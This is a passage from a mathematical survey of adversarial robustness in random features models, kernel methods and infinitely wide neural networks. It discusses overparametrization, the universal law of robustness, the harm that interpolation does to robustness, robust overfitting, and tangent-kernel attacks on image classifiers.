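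When $u$ is a standard Gaussian, the ReLU of $u$, shifted to have mean zero, equals $u/2$ plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with $u$ and has standard deviation 0.30. In the proportional limit, the remainders of different features act like independent noise, so the $m$ features behave like $m$ noisy linear measurements of the input.

### Adversarial training with more features

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, used this limit to calculate the effect of model size. Their inputs have $d$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the label is $y = \langle x, \beta\rangle + \xi$, where $\beta$ has length 1 and $\xi$ is noise of variance $\tau^2$. The model is a weighted sum of $m$ shifted ReLU features with random directions of length 1. Adversarial training chooses the weights $\theta$ by solving

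$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i+\delta_i)\bigr)^2.$$

The inner maximum usually has no formula, but here the perturbation switches so few hidden units on or off that the score changes almost linearly, as in the one-step attacks on random networks. The worst error is therefore $|y_i - f(x_i)| + \varepsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|$. The gradient has nearly the same length $G$ at almost every input, so training minimises the sum of $(|y_i - f(x_i)| + \varepsilon G)^2$. Ribeiro and colleagues' objective for feature perturbations has the same form, with the RKHS norm in place of $G$.

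Hassani and Javanmard then replace the features with noisy linear ones and apply a theorem about Gaussian processes, the convex Gaussian min-max theorem. It turns the optimisation over $m$ weights into one over five numbers, which a computer solves quickly. If $A^2$ is the ordinary test error, their formula for the expected worst squared error on a new input amounts to

$$A^2 + 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;A\,\varepsilon G + \varepsilon^2G^2.$$

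This is the mean of $(A|Z| + \varepsilon G)^2$ for a standard Gaussian $Z$. Simulations with $d = 100$ and $n = 300$ closely match it.

With $n/d = 3$ and almost no attack, the error peaks at $m = n$, where the model can just fit every label, and then falls. It is lowest with infinitely many features. Under attack this changes:

- With noise-free labels and $\varepsilon \le 0.5$, the error is lowest at some finite $m$ above $n$ and rises beyond it.
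- With $\varepsilon \ge 1$, the error rises, peaks at some $m$ above $n$ and falls again, but it always stays above the error of a model that outputs zero for every input.
- With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 100 examples per dimension, the error rises over the whole plotted range of $m/n$.

The comparison with the zero model, which Hassani and Javanmard call somewhat surprising, is less so given how badly the target function itself does under attack. The target has $A^2 = \tau^2$ and $G = 1$, so with $\tau^2 = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ the formula gives it an error of 2.63, whereas the zero model's is 1.5. The best linear predictor, a heavily shrunken copy of the target, only reaches 1.499. A perturbation of length 1 along $\beta$ changes the correct answer by 1, which is as much as the answer typically varies, but the error measure still uses the old label. There is almost nothing useful to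 learn at this budget, so the curves for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ are better evidence that extra features can hurt.

Overfitting causes at least part of the damage. Since $\theta = 0$ is an available solution during training, the trained model's robust loss on the training data is no higher than the zero model's, but on new data it is higher when $\varepsilon \ge 1$. Hassani and Javanmard use no ridge penalty, and a well-chosen one would prevent the trained model from doing worse than the zero model. The linear target also matters, because the nonlinear part of the features can then fit only noise.

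### Attacks that leave the right answer unchanged

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate a model's mistakes from changes in the correct answer. They call an attack consistent if it leaves the true score unchanged. For a linear target with weights $w_\star$, the perturbation must therefore be perpendicular to $w_\star$. If the model has weights $w$, and $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $w_\star$, a consistent $\ell_2$ attack exists exactly when

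$$\varepsilon\,\|w_\perp\| \ge |\langle w, x\rangle|.$$

For an unrestricted attacker, the left-hand side is the full $\|w\|$. When the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $w_\star$ is 0.5, the restriction increases the budget an attacker needs by only 15%. At a cosine of 0.95, the attacker needs 3.2 times the unrestricted budget, and against a perfect model no consistent attack exists.

They then calculate exact error curves for robust training in a model equivalent to random features in the proportional limit. The effect of extra features depends on the error measure and on the ratios. More features can improve overall robustness while making the model more vulnerable on some inputs, and the trends can reverse when the number of features becomes extreme. Extra features might help in this model because the attacker perturbs an underlying input of dimension $d$, and any features beyond the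 first $d$ contain only noise that the attacker can't control. Putting weight on them makes the score vary more without giving the attacker more influence over it, so the attacker can push fewer inputs across the boundary. But a noisier score can also mean more errors when there is no attack.

*Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) extends the same kind of calculation to models trained on the target's gradients as well as its values. Training on gradients would be a natural way to control $G$ directly, but the analysis covers ordinary errors rather than attacks.

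### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's universal law of robustness, from 2021, seems to point the other way from Hassani and Javanmard's result. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. Suppose that a model from a class with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy labels, with a mean squared training error that is $\eta$ below the noise level. For inputs of length about 1, and up to logarithmic factors, the law states that

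$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The law assumes isoperimetry, which means that a fixed function of Lipschitz constant $L$ varies by only about $L/\sqrt d$ over typical inputs, as it does for Gaussian inputs. Its average product with $n$ independent noise terms is then about $L/\sqrt{nd}$, so the chance that it matches the noise to a degree $\eta$ is about $e^{-\eta^2nd/L^2}$. A class with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, ignoring a logarithm in the exponent, so one of them can match the noise only if $p$ is at least about $\eta^2nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the law.

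For $n = 60{,}000$ and $d = 784$, the product $nd$ is about 47 million:

| Parameters | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 |
| 1 million | 6.9 |
| 10 million | 2.2 |
| 47 million | 1.0 |

A model typically needs only one parameter per label to fit the labels, but about 784 per label to fit them smoothly. At a Lipschitz constant of 28, a perturbation 0.036 times the image's length could lower a score from 1 to 0. A random linear classifier fails at the same distance.

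These numbers are only a rough guide to real images. The pixels of an image are strongly correlated, so the effective dimension is below 784. Clean labels also weaken the bound. If the model fits only 0.01 below the noise level, the 28 becomes 0.28, which is too small to rule anything out. The constant in the law is also small in the proofs. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives it as 1/512, before the logarithm.

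Applying the law to a kernel machine requires counting the stored training images as parameters, because they depend on the data. A Gaussian kernel machine trained on 60,000 images has 60,000 coefficients in the two-class case, but the images bring its total to 47.1 million parameters. The law therefore doesn't rule out such a machine fitting noisy labels with a Lipschitz constant near 1.

In a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units, $p$ is about $md$, so the bound becomes $\sqrt{n/m}$. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured this bound for weights of any size, but Bubeck and Sellke's proof limits the size of the weights. With three layers and unlimited weights, the law can fail. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, up to one logarithmic factor. The proof shows that huge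 weights cannot cancel to give a smooth function with hidden complexity. Each unit bends the function along its own hyperplane, and bends on different hyperplanes can't cancel. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can change slope by at most $2L$ at any bend.

The factor $d$ comes from the assumption about the inputs. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness Beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any distribution on a bounded region, and their lower bound is only $\sqrt{n/p}$. Peter proves the full $\sqrt{nd/p}$ bound for inputs with heavier tails than a Gaussian, but only while $p$ times a logarithm of at least 3.9 stays below about $61n$. For 60,000 examples, this means fewer than a million parameters. Beyond that, Peter's bound falls like $1/p$ instead of $1/\sqrt p$, so it doesn't show that fitting such inputs smoothly takes 47 million parameters.

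### Why random features stay sensitive

The law says how many parameters a smooth fit needs, not whether training will find one. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, studied the solution that gradient descent reaches from zero, without adversarial training. They measure its sensitivity at a test input $z$ by

$$S(z) = \|z\|_2\,\|\nabla f(z)\|_2,$$

which is roughly the change in the score when an attacker moves the input by its own length, if the gradient stays constant. For a score of size about 1, they count the model as robust if $S(z)$ stays bounded as the problem grows.

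For random features, $S(z)$ is provably at least of order $n^{1/6}$ regardless of the number of features $m$, provided that $m$ is well above both $n$ and $d$. To fit the label noise, the model needs a gradient whose size depends on how strongly the features at the test input interact with those at the training inputs, relative to the size of the kernel matrix. Both grow in proportion to $m$, so $m$ cancels, leaving a quantity of order $d/\sqrt n$. This is at least $n^{1/6}$ when $n$ is below $d^{3/2}$, which the theorem also assumes. For images with 784 pixels, $d^{3/2}$ is about 22,000, so a training set of 60,000 images violates this assumption.

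Once the model is close to its limiting kernel machine, more features barely change the function and so cannot make it much smoother.

The theorem requires the activation to have a nonzero average slope when its input is a standard Gaussian. Tanh has a positive average slope, but $u^2$ has an average slope of zero because its slopes at $u$ and $-u$ cancel. The same cancellation occurs for any even activation, so the features have no linear part.

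A small example shows why the linear part matters. Take 100 random inputs of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, with random labels $\pm1$. The inputs are nearly perpendicular, so both of these functions roughly fit the labels:

$$f_1(x) = \sum_i y_i\langle x, x_i\rangle, \qquad f_2(x) = \sum_i y_i\langle x, x_i\rangle^2.$$

The gradient of $f_1$ is $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which has length about 10 everywhere. In the gradient of $f_2$, each term also contains a factor $2\langle x, x_i\rangle$. At a new input this factor is about 0.06, so the gradient's length falls to about 0.6.

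Bombari and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments. They trained random features models on 400, 800 and 1,600 Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions, and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The sensitivity was much higher with tanh than with $u^2$. As the number of features grew, it kept falling with $u^2$ but appeared to level off with tanh on the Gaussian data.

Like Zhu and colleagues' measure, though, sensitivity ignores the size of the score. In the small example, the typical score at a new input is 0.32 for $f_1$ and 0.017 for $f_2$. Dividing these scores by the gradients gives estimated distances of 0.032 and 0.027, so predictions from the function with the much smaller gradient are about as easy to flip. Random labels are an extreme case, because the labels of new inputs can't be predicted. Activation functions that are even can also reduce accuracy. Without offsets,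 they give $x$ and $-x$ the same score, so on Hassani and Javanmard's linear target such a model could do no better than always predicting zero.

### A tangent kernel that reaches the law's limit

With the neural tangent kernel of a finite network, more parameters can help. Bombari and colleagues consider a network with one hidden layer and an even activation, and make its initial output zero by subtracting two identical halves. If each half has $m$ units, the model has $p = 2md$ parameters. When $m$ is at least of order $n$, they prove that the sensitivity is at most of order

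$$\log m\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

which matches the universal law apart from the logarithm. The model is therefore robust in their sense once $m$ is sufficiently larger than $n$. In experiments, the sensitivity again kept falling with $u^2$, whereas with tanh it levelled off at a value about ten times higher.

The proof also requires $m$ to be at most of order $d$. Together with the condition on $n$, this limits the robust regime to datasets with fewer examples than dimensions. The 60,000 greyscale images would need a hidden layer of tens of thousands of units, far more than the 784 pixels, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem does show that label noise alone doesn't force a lazily trained model to be sensitive.

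### Memorisation against robustness

Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, asks how much sensitivity a model must accept for each bit of noise it fits. The Lipschitz constant can be large because of one steep spot that no real input ever reaches. Dohmatob therefore uses the root mean square length of the gradient over the inputs, which lie on a sphere of radius 1. For kernels that depend on the inner product of the inputs and have a linear part, and with fewer examples than dimensions, this average gradient is at least

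$$(\text{noise level} - \text{training error})\,\sqrt n,$$

up to constants and logarithms. On a sphere these kernels include the Gaussian and the Laplacian kernel, as well as the ReLU kernels of infinitely wide networks. Random features models obey the same bound when $m$ is proportional to $d$. For finite tangent kernels with $m$ hidden units, $\sqrt n$ becomes $\sqrt{n/m}$.

The bound holds for every weighted sum of kernel values at the training inputs, whatever loss or penalty produced the coefficients. In kernel ridge regression with 400 random labels of $\pm1$, for example, the noise level is 1 and an exact fit needs an average gradient of order 20. A ridge penalty that raises the training error to 0.5 halves the bound, and one that raises it to 1 removes the bound. This trade-off concerns only label noise, so the bound is uninformative when the labels have almost none, even if the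 kernel machine fits them all.

For random features, Dohmatob proved that the bound is tight in the proportional limit. A fixed penalty changes the constant but not the growth with $\sqrt n$. Without a penalty, the gradient becomes even larger at $n = m$, where the model can only just fit the labels.

Experiments with 300 dimensions ($d$) and 600 features ($m$) showed peaks in both the gradient and the test error at $n = d$ and $n = m$. Larger penalties lowered the gradient and removed the peaks, while noisier labels made the peaks worse. The theory explains the peak at $n = m$ but not the one at $n = d$. An experiment that varies only the number of features could therefore show robustness getting better or worse, depending on which side of a peak the models lie.

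### Why real images gave a different result

In their 2026 experiments, Yadav and colleagues found that more random features made Gaussian models steadily more robust, and they say that this calls the practical validity of Hassani and Javanmard's result into question. The studies differ in almost everything else:

| | Hassani and Javanmard | Bombari and colleagues | Dohmatob | Yadav and colleagues |
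|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Gaussian, equal variance in all directions | Concentrated data on a sphere | Uniform on a sphere | Images |
| Labels | Linear function, with or without noise | Any function plus noise | Noisy | Image classes |
| Training | Square loss, adversarial, no penalty | Square loss, exact fit | Any method that fits below the noise level | Square loss or cross-entropy, with a ridge penalty |
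| Measure | Worst squared error | Gradient at a test input | Average gradient | Accuracy under attack |

The range of model sizes differs too. With ten classes, Yadav and colleagues used at most 60,000 features for 60,000 training images, so their models hardly enter the range with more features than examples. Their two-class tests go further, with up to 20,000 features for about 12,000 images. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because the image datasets have about 77 examples per dimension, and at 100 examples per dimension Hassani and Javanmard's error already rises as $m$ grows, even while $m$ is below $n$.

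Yadav and colleagues suspect the assumption that all directions of the input are equally important. Vilucchio and colleagues' calculations give this some support. In their linear model, as the input variance concentrates in fewer directions, consistent attacks become rarer for every predictor they consider. But they assume that the target lies along the direction of greatest variance, which need not be true for images.

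The labels and the measure could matter just as much. Bombari and colleagues' and Dohmatob's lower bounds shrink to zero as label noise disappears, and the image datasets probably have little label noise. Squared error also rises when an attack lowers the correct class's score from 1 to 0.5, whereas accuracy doesn't change until another class scores higher. And on images, extra features help the model fit nonlinear differences between classes.

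One could distinguish between these explanations by retraining the Gaussian random features models on FashionMNIST with a fifth of the labels replaced at random, no ridge penalty, and up to several hundred thousand features. If robust accuracy then stopped improving or fell, while models trained on the original labels under the same conditions kept improving, label noise would be the likely cause. If both kept improving, the cause would more likely be the inputs, the target or the measure.

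## Infinitely wide networks stopped early or trained to fit every label

A network in the NTK limit trained indefinitely converges to the minimum-norm interpolant, which fits even noisy labels exactly. Hou and colleagues prove that in regression with noisy labels, a network whose training is stopped at the right time is as robust as any method can be, up to a constant factor. The interpolant's error under attack can grow without limit as the amount of training data increases.

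### The best possible error under attack

Suppose that the inputs fill the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ fairly evenly. Each label is $Y_i = f^*(X_i) + \xi_i$, where $f^*$ is an unknown true function and $\xi_i$ is independent noise with standard deviation $\tau$. An attacker can move a new input $X$ by a Euclidean distance of up to $r$. The adversarial risk of an estimate $\hat f$ is

$$R_r(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sup_{\|x'-X\|\le r}\bigl(\hat f(x') - f^*(X)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

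This compares the prediction at the perturbed input with the true value at the original one. At $r = 0$ it is the ordinary mean squared error.

How small the risk can get depends on the smoothness $s$ of the true function. For a whole number $s$, this means roughly that $f^*$ has $s$ derivatives whose squares have a finite average over the cube. Hou and colleagues limit the overall size of these derivatives and look for the method with the lowest risk on the hardest function within the limit. Up to constants, that lowest risk is

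$$r^{2\min(1,s)} + n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

The second term is the ordinary estimation error, which shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows, though slowly in high dimensions. The first term doesn't depend on $n$, because even the true function has an error under attack, as Hassani and Javanmard's linear target does. A function with a slope of about 1 changes by about $r$ over a distance of $r$, and squaring gives $r^2$. When $s$ is below 1, the function can be rough enough to change by $r^s$ over the same distance.

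With $d = 5$, $s = 3$, $r = 0.05$ and all constants equal to one, the first term is 0.0025, and the second falls to the same value near $n = 59{,}000$. Increasing $n$ tenfold from there would lower the total only from 0.0050 to 0.0032.

### Why stopping early is enough

The ReLU tangent kernel suits this problem because its RKHS consists of the functions with smoothness $(d+1)/2$, which is 3 in five dimensions. To bound the network's risk, Hou and colleagues use the inequality $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2 + 2b^2$:

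$$R_r(\hat f) \le 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl(\hat f(X) - f^*(X)\bigr)^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{\|x'-X\|\le r}\bigl(\hat f(x') - \hat f(X)\bigr)^2.$$

The first part is the ordinary error. Earlier work showed that it reaches the best possible rate if training stops at time $n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$. The second part is the average damage from moving the input. In two or more dimensions, it is at most a constant times $r^2\|\hat f\|^2$, where the norm measures the size of the derivatives. Stopping at that time also keeps the expected norm bounded as $n$ grows, so both parts are of the best possible order. The proof assumes $s > d/2$, which ensures that the true function is bounded.

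The right stopping time depends on $s$, which nobody knows in practice. Hou and colleagues also construct a kernel ridge method that adapts to an unknown $s$, but its guarantee is worse by a factor of $(\ln n)^5$, which is about 160,000 at $n = 59{,}000$.

In the five-dimensional example, the stopping time is about 400. The theorem on the harm of overfitting applies from time $n^{6/d+1}$, which is about $3 \times 10^{10}$. This is so late because the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is proportional to the distance between the two closest training inputs, and the network takes a very long time to fit different noise in the labels of two nearly identical inputs. The theorems do not determine the risk between the two times.

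### What fitting the noise adds

An attacker who can move the input by $r$ can reach roughly $nr^d$ training inputs. The interpolant returns the noisy label at each of them, so the attacker picks the one with the most extreme noise. This noise tends to be larger when there are more inputs to choose from. The largest of 100 Gaussian noise terms averages $2.5\tau$, and the largest of 10,000 averages $3.9\tau$. The square of the maximum grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of terms. Hou and colleagues accordingly prove that the interpolant's risk is at least a constant times $\log(nr^d)$ once $nr^d$ is large.

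This argument uses nothing about the kernel except that the function passes through the labels. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, derive a limit for every method that fits all training labels to within a tolerance $\delta$. Its lowest possible risk has the two terms above, for a closely related definition of smoothness, plus

$$\int_{[0,1]^d} \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|X_i - x\|\le r}\bigl(|\xi_i| - \delta\bigr)_+^2\,dx.$$

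Here $(u)_+$ means $u$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The proof of the lower bound uses a true function that is zero everywhere, so the labels are pure noise and any prediction within $\delta$ of the label at $X_i$ must be at least $|\xi_i| - \delta$ in size. The proof of the upper bound starts with an estimator that is already robust and changes its value only at the training inputs, just enough to come within $\delta$ of each label. These changes do not affect the ordinary error, because a new input almost never coincides with a training input, but an attacker can move the input onto one.

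The extra term becomes harmless when $\delta$ is at least a constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$. Fitting the labels to within such a tolerance hardly counts as interpolation, because the tolerance is wide enough to cover almost all the noise. Among 59,000 Gaussian noise terms, the largest is typically a little over $4\tau$. With a fixed $\delta$, the extra term is about $nr^d$ when $nr^d$ is small and grows like $\log(nr^d)$ when $nr^d$ is large. When $nr^d$ is large, the method does worse than always predicting zero, whose risk stays bounded.

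In the five-dimensional example, with constants and noise variance equal to one, the damage starts well before the attacker can usually reach a training input:

| Examples | Best possible risk | Added by fitting every label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.010 | 0.0025 | 0.012 |
| 59,000 | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| 590,000 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

More data helps a method that ignores the noise, but it makes things worse for one that fits the noise, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. Adding parameters does not fix this problem here, whereas the universal law of robustness allows a large enough model to fit noise smoothly when the inputs are high-dimensional.

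Peng and Yang's simulations with one input variable show the same pattern. These are median risks for the true function $x^3 - x$ with 80 training examples:

| Method | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, not interpolating | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, moved to within 0.3 of each label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel, exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
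| Minimum-norm ReLU network, exact fit | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The singular kernel gives a training input infinite weight at its own location, which forces an exact fit. On another function, at $r = 0.1$, increasing the number of examples from 80 to 300 lowered the non-interpolating method's risk from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the singular kernel's risk from 1.233 to 2.246. The network in the last row minimises the size of all its weights, including those in the first layer, so it isn't a fixed-kernel model. Its results varied widely between runs, but there is no sign in them that learning features would avoid the problem.

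They also trained an ordinary network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel consumption of cars from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its test error without an attack rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while its error under attack at $r = 0.1$ more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The relative rise was smaller with all the predictors included, as expected if the training points lie further apart in more dimensions.

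### Spikes that ordinary test error misses

Interpolating with the ordinary ReLU tangent kernel is a bad idea even without an attacker. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, prove that in a fixed dimension its extra error never falls to zero, however many noisy examples it gets. They then design kernels that do interpolate safely on average, by adding a very narrow kernel to an ordinary one:

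$$k(x,z) = \tilde k(x,z) + \rho\,\check k(x,z).$$

The narrow kernel $\check k$ is 1 when the inputs coincide and almost 0 for any two distinct training inputs, so its kernel matrix is close to the identity. The coefficients that fit every label are then $\alpha = (\tilde{\mathbf K} + \rho I)^{-1}Y$, the same as in ridge regression with the ordinary kernel $\tilde k$. The narrow part vanishes away from the training inputs, leaving the smooth ridge solution. At $X_i$ it adds $\rho\alpha_i$, the difference between the label and the ridge prediction.

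Haas and colleagues extended this to neural networks by adding a small high-frequency sine wave to the ReLU. A network with 20,000 hidden units and this activation fitted 15 noisy points on a circle and still predicted almost as well as possible between them.

Hou and colleagues prove that a kernel of this type has a risk of at least order $\log(nr^d)$ under attack, although its ordinary error goes to zero. Their version adds a Laplacian kernel of width $n^{-3/d}$ to the tangent kernel. At $d = 5$ and $n = 59{,}000$, the width is 0.0014. The probability that a random test input lies within one width of a training input is about 1.5 in a billion, so the spikes have almost no effect on the average error. But an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can reach a training input from about one test input in ten. An interpolating model can therefore have nearly perfect standard test error but poor robustness.

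### Risk curves and an attempt at smoothing

Hou and colleagues also computed the exact predictions of infinitely wide networks at each moment of training. They used a noisy sine curve in one dimension, a similar function in five dimensions, and a medical dataset with ten variables for predicting diabetes progression. In all three cases, the risk fell at first and rose later. It rose drastically in one dimension and levelled off at a high value in the other two cases.

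The one-dimensional curve supports the theory better than the five-dimensional one. With 400 training points in five dimensions, fewer than one in a thousand balls of radius 0.05 contain a training point. An attacker could hardly ever move an input onto a noisily labelled point, so the later rise is more likely to come from ordinary overfitting, which raises the error with or without an attack.

Hou and colleagues trained a real network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on ten points in one dimension and found the same U-shaped risk. At the best stopping time, the learned function was smooth and close to the true one, but by the end of training it had sharp peaks at the noisy training points.

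Randomised smoothing was tested as a repair for the interpolating networks. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to many copies of the input, discards the most extreme predictions and averages the rest. This kept the risk stable on the one-dimensional data even after a million steps, but worked poorly on the five-dimensional and medical data. One possible reason is that trimming removes narrow spikes, which most of the noisy copies miss, but not the broader distortions that overfitting causes when training points are far apart.

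### Adversarial training that wears off

Early stopping also matters in adversarial training, which makes a network less robust if it goes on too long. Fu and Wang (2023) explain this with the tangent kernel in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*.

Their attacker has no fixed perturbation budget. It follows the gradient of the squared loss from each training input for a fixed search time $S$, at a speed $\eta_i$ that sets the strength of the attack. In their linear approximation, the input gradient of the score stays at its initial value $\nabla f_0(x_i)$. If the network's error on the clean input is $e_i$, the attack then increases it to

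$$w_i e_i, \qquad w_i = \exp\bigl(\eta_i S\,\|\nabla f_0(x_i)\|^2\bigr) \ge 1.$$

Adversarial training thus amounts to ordinary training with a weight on each example. With $W$ for the diagonal matrix of weights, and leaving out a constant factor, the errors change as

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -\mathbf K W e.$$

The quantity $e^\top\mathbf K^{-1}e$ therefore falls at the rate $2\sum_i w_i e_i^2$, which is positive until every error is zero. Throughout training, the network equals its starting function plus a weighted sum of kernel values at the clean training inputs. Only one such sum fits all the labels, so training with the attacks ends at the same function as ordinary training, and any robustness gained earlier in training eventually disappears.

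Fu and Wang derive this conclusion from an explicit formula for the network at each time. They suggest that very strong attacks might prevent the return, but this can't happen in their linear equations, because $e^\top\mathbf K^{-1}e$ keeps falling however large the weights are.

The choice of attack matters more, because once the network fits a clean label exactly, the gradient of the squared loss is zero at that input and this attack cannot perturb it. PGD from a random starting point can still find errors within its budget wherever the function is steep, and training against it would continue to change the network. The theorem therefore explains well how robustness can wear off as an attack weakens, but it doesn't establish that standard adversarial training of a wide network ends at the ordinary interpolant. Also, the proof that a wide network follows the linear equations covers any fixed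 training time, but not the infinite-time limit.

### Choosing a training time for each example

The formula suggested a new way to train an infinitely wide network, which Fu and Wang call Adv-NTK. It predicts with

$$f(x) = K(x,X)\,\mathbf K^{-1}\bigl(I - e^{-\mathbf K D}\bigr)Y,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix. If every diagonal entry is the same, this is ordinary early stopping. Adv-NTK learns a separate entry for each training image and class, in effect choosing how long to train on each label. The kernel stays fixed. Fu and Wang built the predictor from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and tuned $D$ against PGD attacks on another 2,000.

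These are robust accuracies in per cent on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, under PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The finite networks had adversarial training on the same 12,000 images:

| Architecture | Finite network, adversarially trained | Infinite width, interpolating | Infinite width, Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 26.9 | 2.8 | 23.5 |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 21.1 | 4.7 | 21.9 |
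| Fully connected, 10 layers | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 12.6 | 1.3 | 26.8 |
| Convolutional, 5 layers | 11.1 | 1.7 | 23.5 |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 10.0 | 3.5 | 13.1 |

Adv-NTK beats the finite network in most rows, but several of those networks scored 10%, which is no better than guessing. Fu and Wang compare Adv-NTK with the networks at the end of training, and note that it did not beat the best network found during training. On SVHN at 4/255, a finite convolutional network with four layers had 58.5% accuracy under attack, and its Adv-NTK counterpart had 31.7%. The test attack had only ten steps and was the same kind used to tune $D$, so a stronger attack might lower the Adv-NTK figures.

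The interpolating column matters more for whether vulnerability requires feature learning. A model that ignored the image would keep 10% accuracy, and most of these fixed-kernel models keep less than 5%, which is too low for a weak attack to explain.

### Image classes with few wrong labels

Fitting noise is unlikely to be the main reason for those failures, because CIFAR-10's labels are mostly correct and Peng and Yang's extra term for an exact fit is proportional to the noise variance. Lowering the noise standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 shrinks the damage at 59,000 examples in the table above from 0.018 to 0.00018, which is far below the best possible risk, and removing the noise entirely reduces the damage to zero.

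Image data also have too many dimensions for the attacker to reach other training inputs. The critical budget is about $n^{-1/d}$. For 60,000 evenly spread inputs, this is 0.00002 in one dimension, 0.11 in five and 0.99 in 784. Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, but even with 15 directions the critical budget would be 0.48.

In classification, noise takes the form of wrong labels. If 1% of the training labels are wrong and the model fits them all, an attacker who can reach one training input has a 1% chance of finding a wrong label, and an attacker who can reach 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one. A kernel machine may also predict the wrong class in a region around a mislabelled image, so the attacker might not have to reach the image itself. For regression, the theory gives a growing squared error, but a classification error can't get any larger once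 the predicted class is wrong. This makes it less surprising that kernel machines close to interpolation held up well on greyscale images in Yadav and colleagues' tests.

An interpolating model can still be vulnerable when the labels are clean, however. Peng and Yang's limit is the risk of the best interpolating method, and the model that training finds may have a much higher risk. Hou and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Donhauser and colleagues that overfitted estimators can be fragile in high dimensions even without noise.

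The Adv-NTK results suggest that fitting labels less closely can still help when few of them are wrong. Adv-NTK raised the three-layer convolutional kernel's robust accuracy from 1.3% to 26.8% without changing the kernel. But it adjusts about 100,000 numbers to resist attacks, and this tuning may account for part of the gain. Applying ordinary early stopping to the same kernels, with one training time for all images, would separate the two effects.

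## Predicting a network's adversarial examples from its tangent kernel

Fitted noise probably doesn't explain why Fu and Wang's interpolating kernels failed under attack. Tsilivis and Kempe looked for the source of this kind of vulnerability in the eigenvectors of the tangent kernel. They also tested whether adversarial examples computed from the kernel alone fool real networks.

### An attack that needs no trained weights

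At training time $t$, the coefficients in an infinitely wide network's prediction are $\alpha(t) = K(X,X)^{-1}(I - e^{-tK(X,X)/n})\,Y$. With two classes and the logistic loss, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = -\frac{y}{1+e^{y f_t(x)}}\,\nabla f_t(x).$$

The denominator is always positive, so it affects the gradient's length but not the sign of any entry. The one-step $\ell_\infty$ attack is therefore

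$$\tilde x = x - \varepsilon\, y\,\mathrm{sign}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i(t)\,\nabla_x K(x,x_i)\Bigr).$$

The formula contains no trained weights. The architecture determines $K$, and the training set supplies the inputs and labels, so someone who knows both can calculate the adversarial examples before anyone trains the network. Biggio and colleagues' attackers could also work without knowing the model, but they had to query the detector for labels and train a surrogate. Here the attacker skips both steps but needs the real training data.

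Tsilivis and Kempe tested the formula on networks with one hidden layer, where only the hidden weights are trained. If $u$ is the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $x_i$, the kernel and its gradient are

$$K(x,x_i) = \tfrac12\kappa_0(u)\,\langle x,x_i\rangle, \qquad \nabla_x K(x,x_i) = \tfrac12\kappa_0(u)\,x_i + \frac{u}{2\pi\sqrt{1-u^2}}\,x_i^\perp,$$

where $x_i^\perp$ is the part of $x_i$ perpendicular to $x$. For images with no negative pixel values, the first term of the gradient has between 25% and 50% of the length of $x_i$, and the second at most 16%. Each training image therefore pulls the gradient mostly along itself, and the attack direction is roughly the sign pattern of a weighted blend of training images.

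### Wide networks with one hidden layer

The networks had 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units. Tsilivis and Kempe trained them with the square loss for 100,000 epochs, on all ten MNIST digits and on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes. They used three random initializations per dataset and subtracted each network's initial output before taking any measurements.

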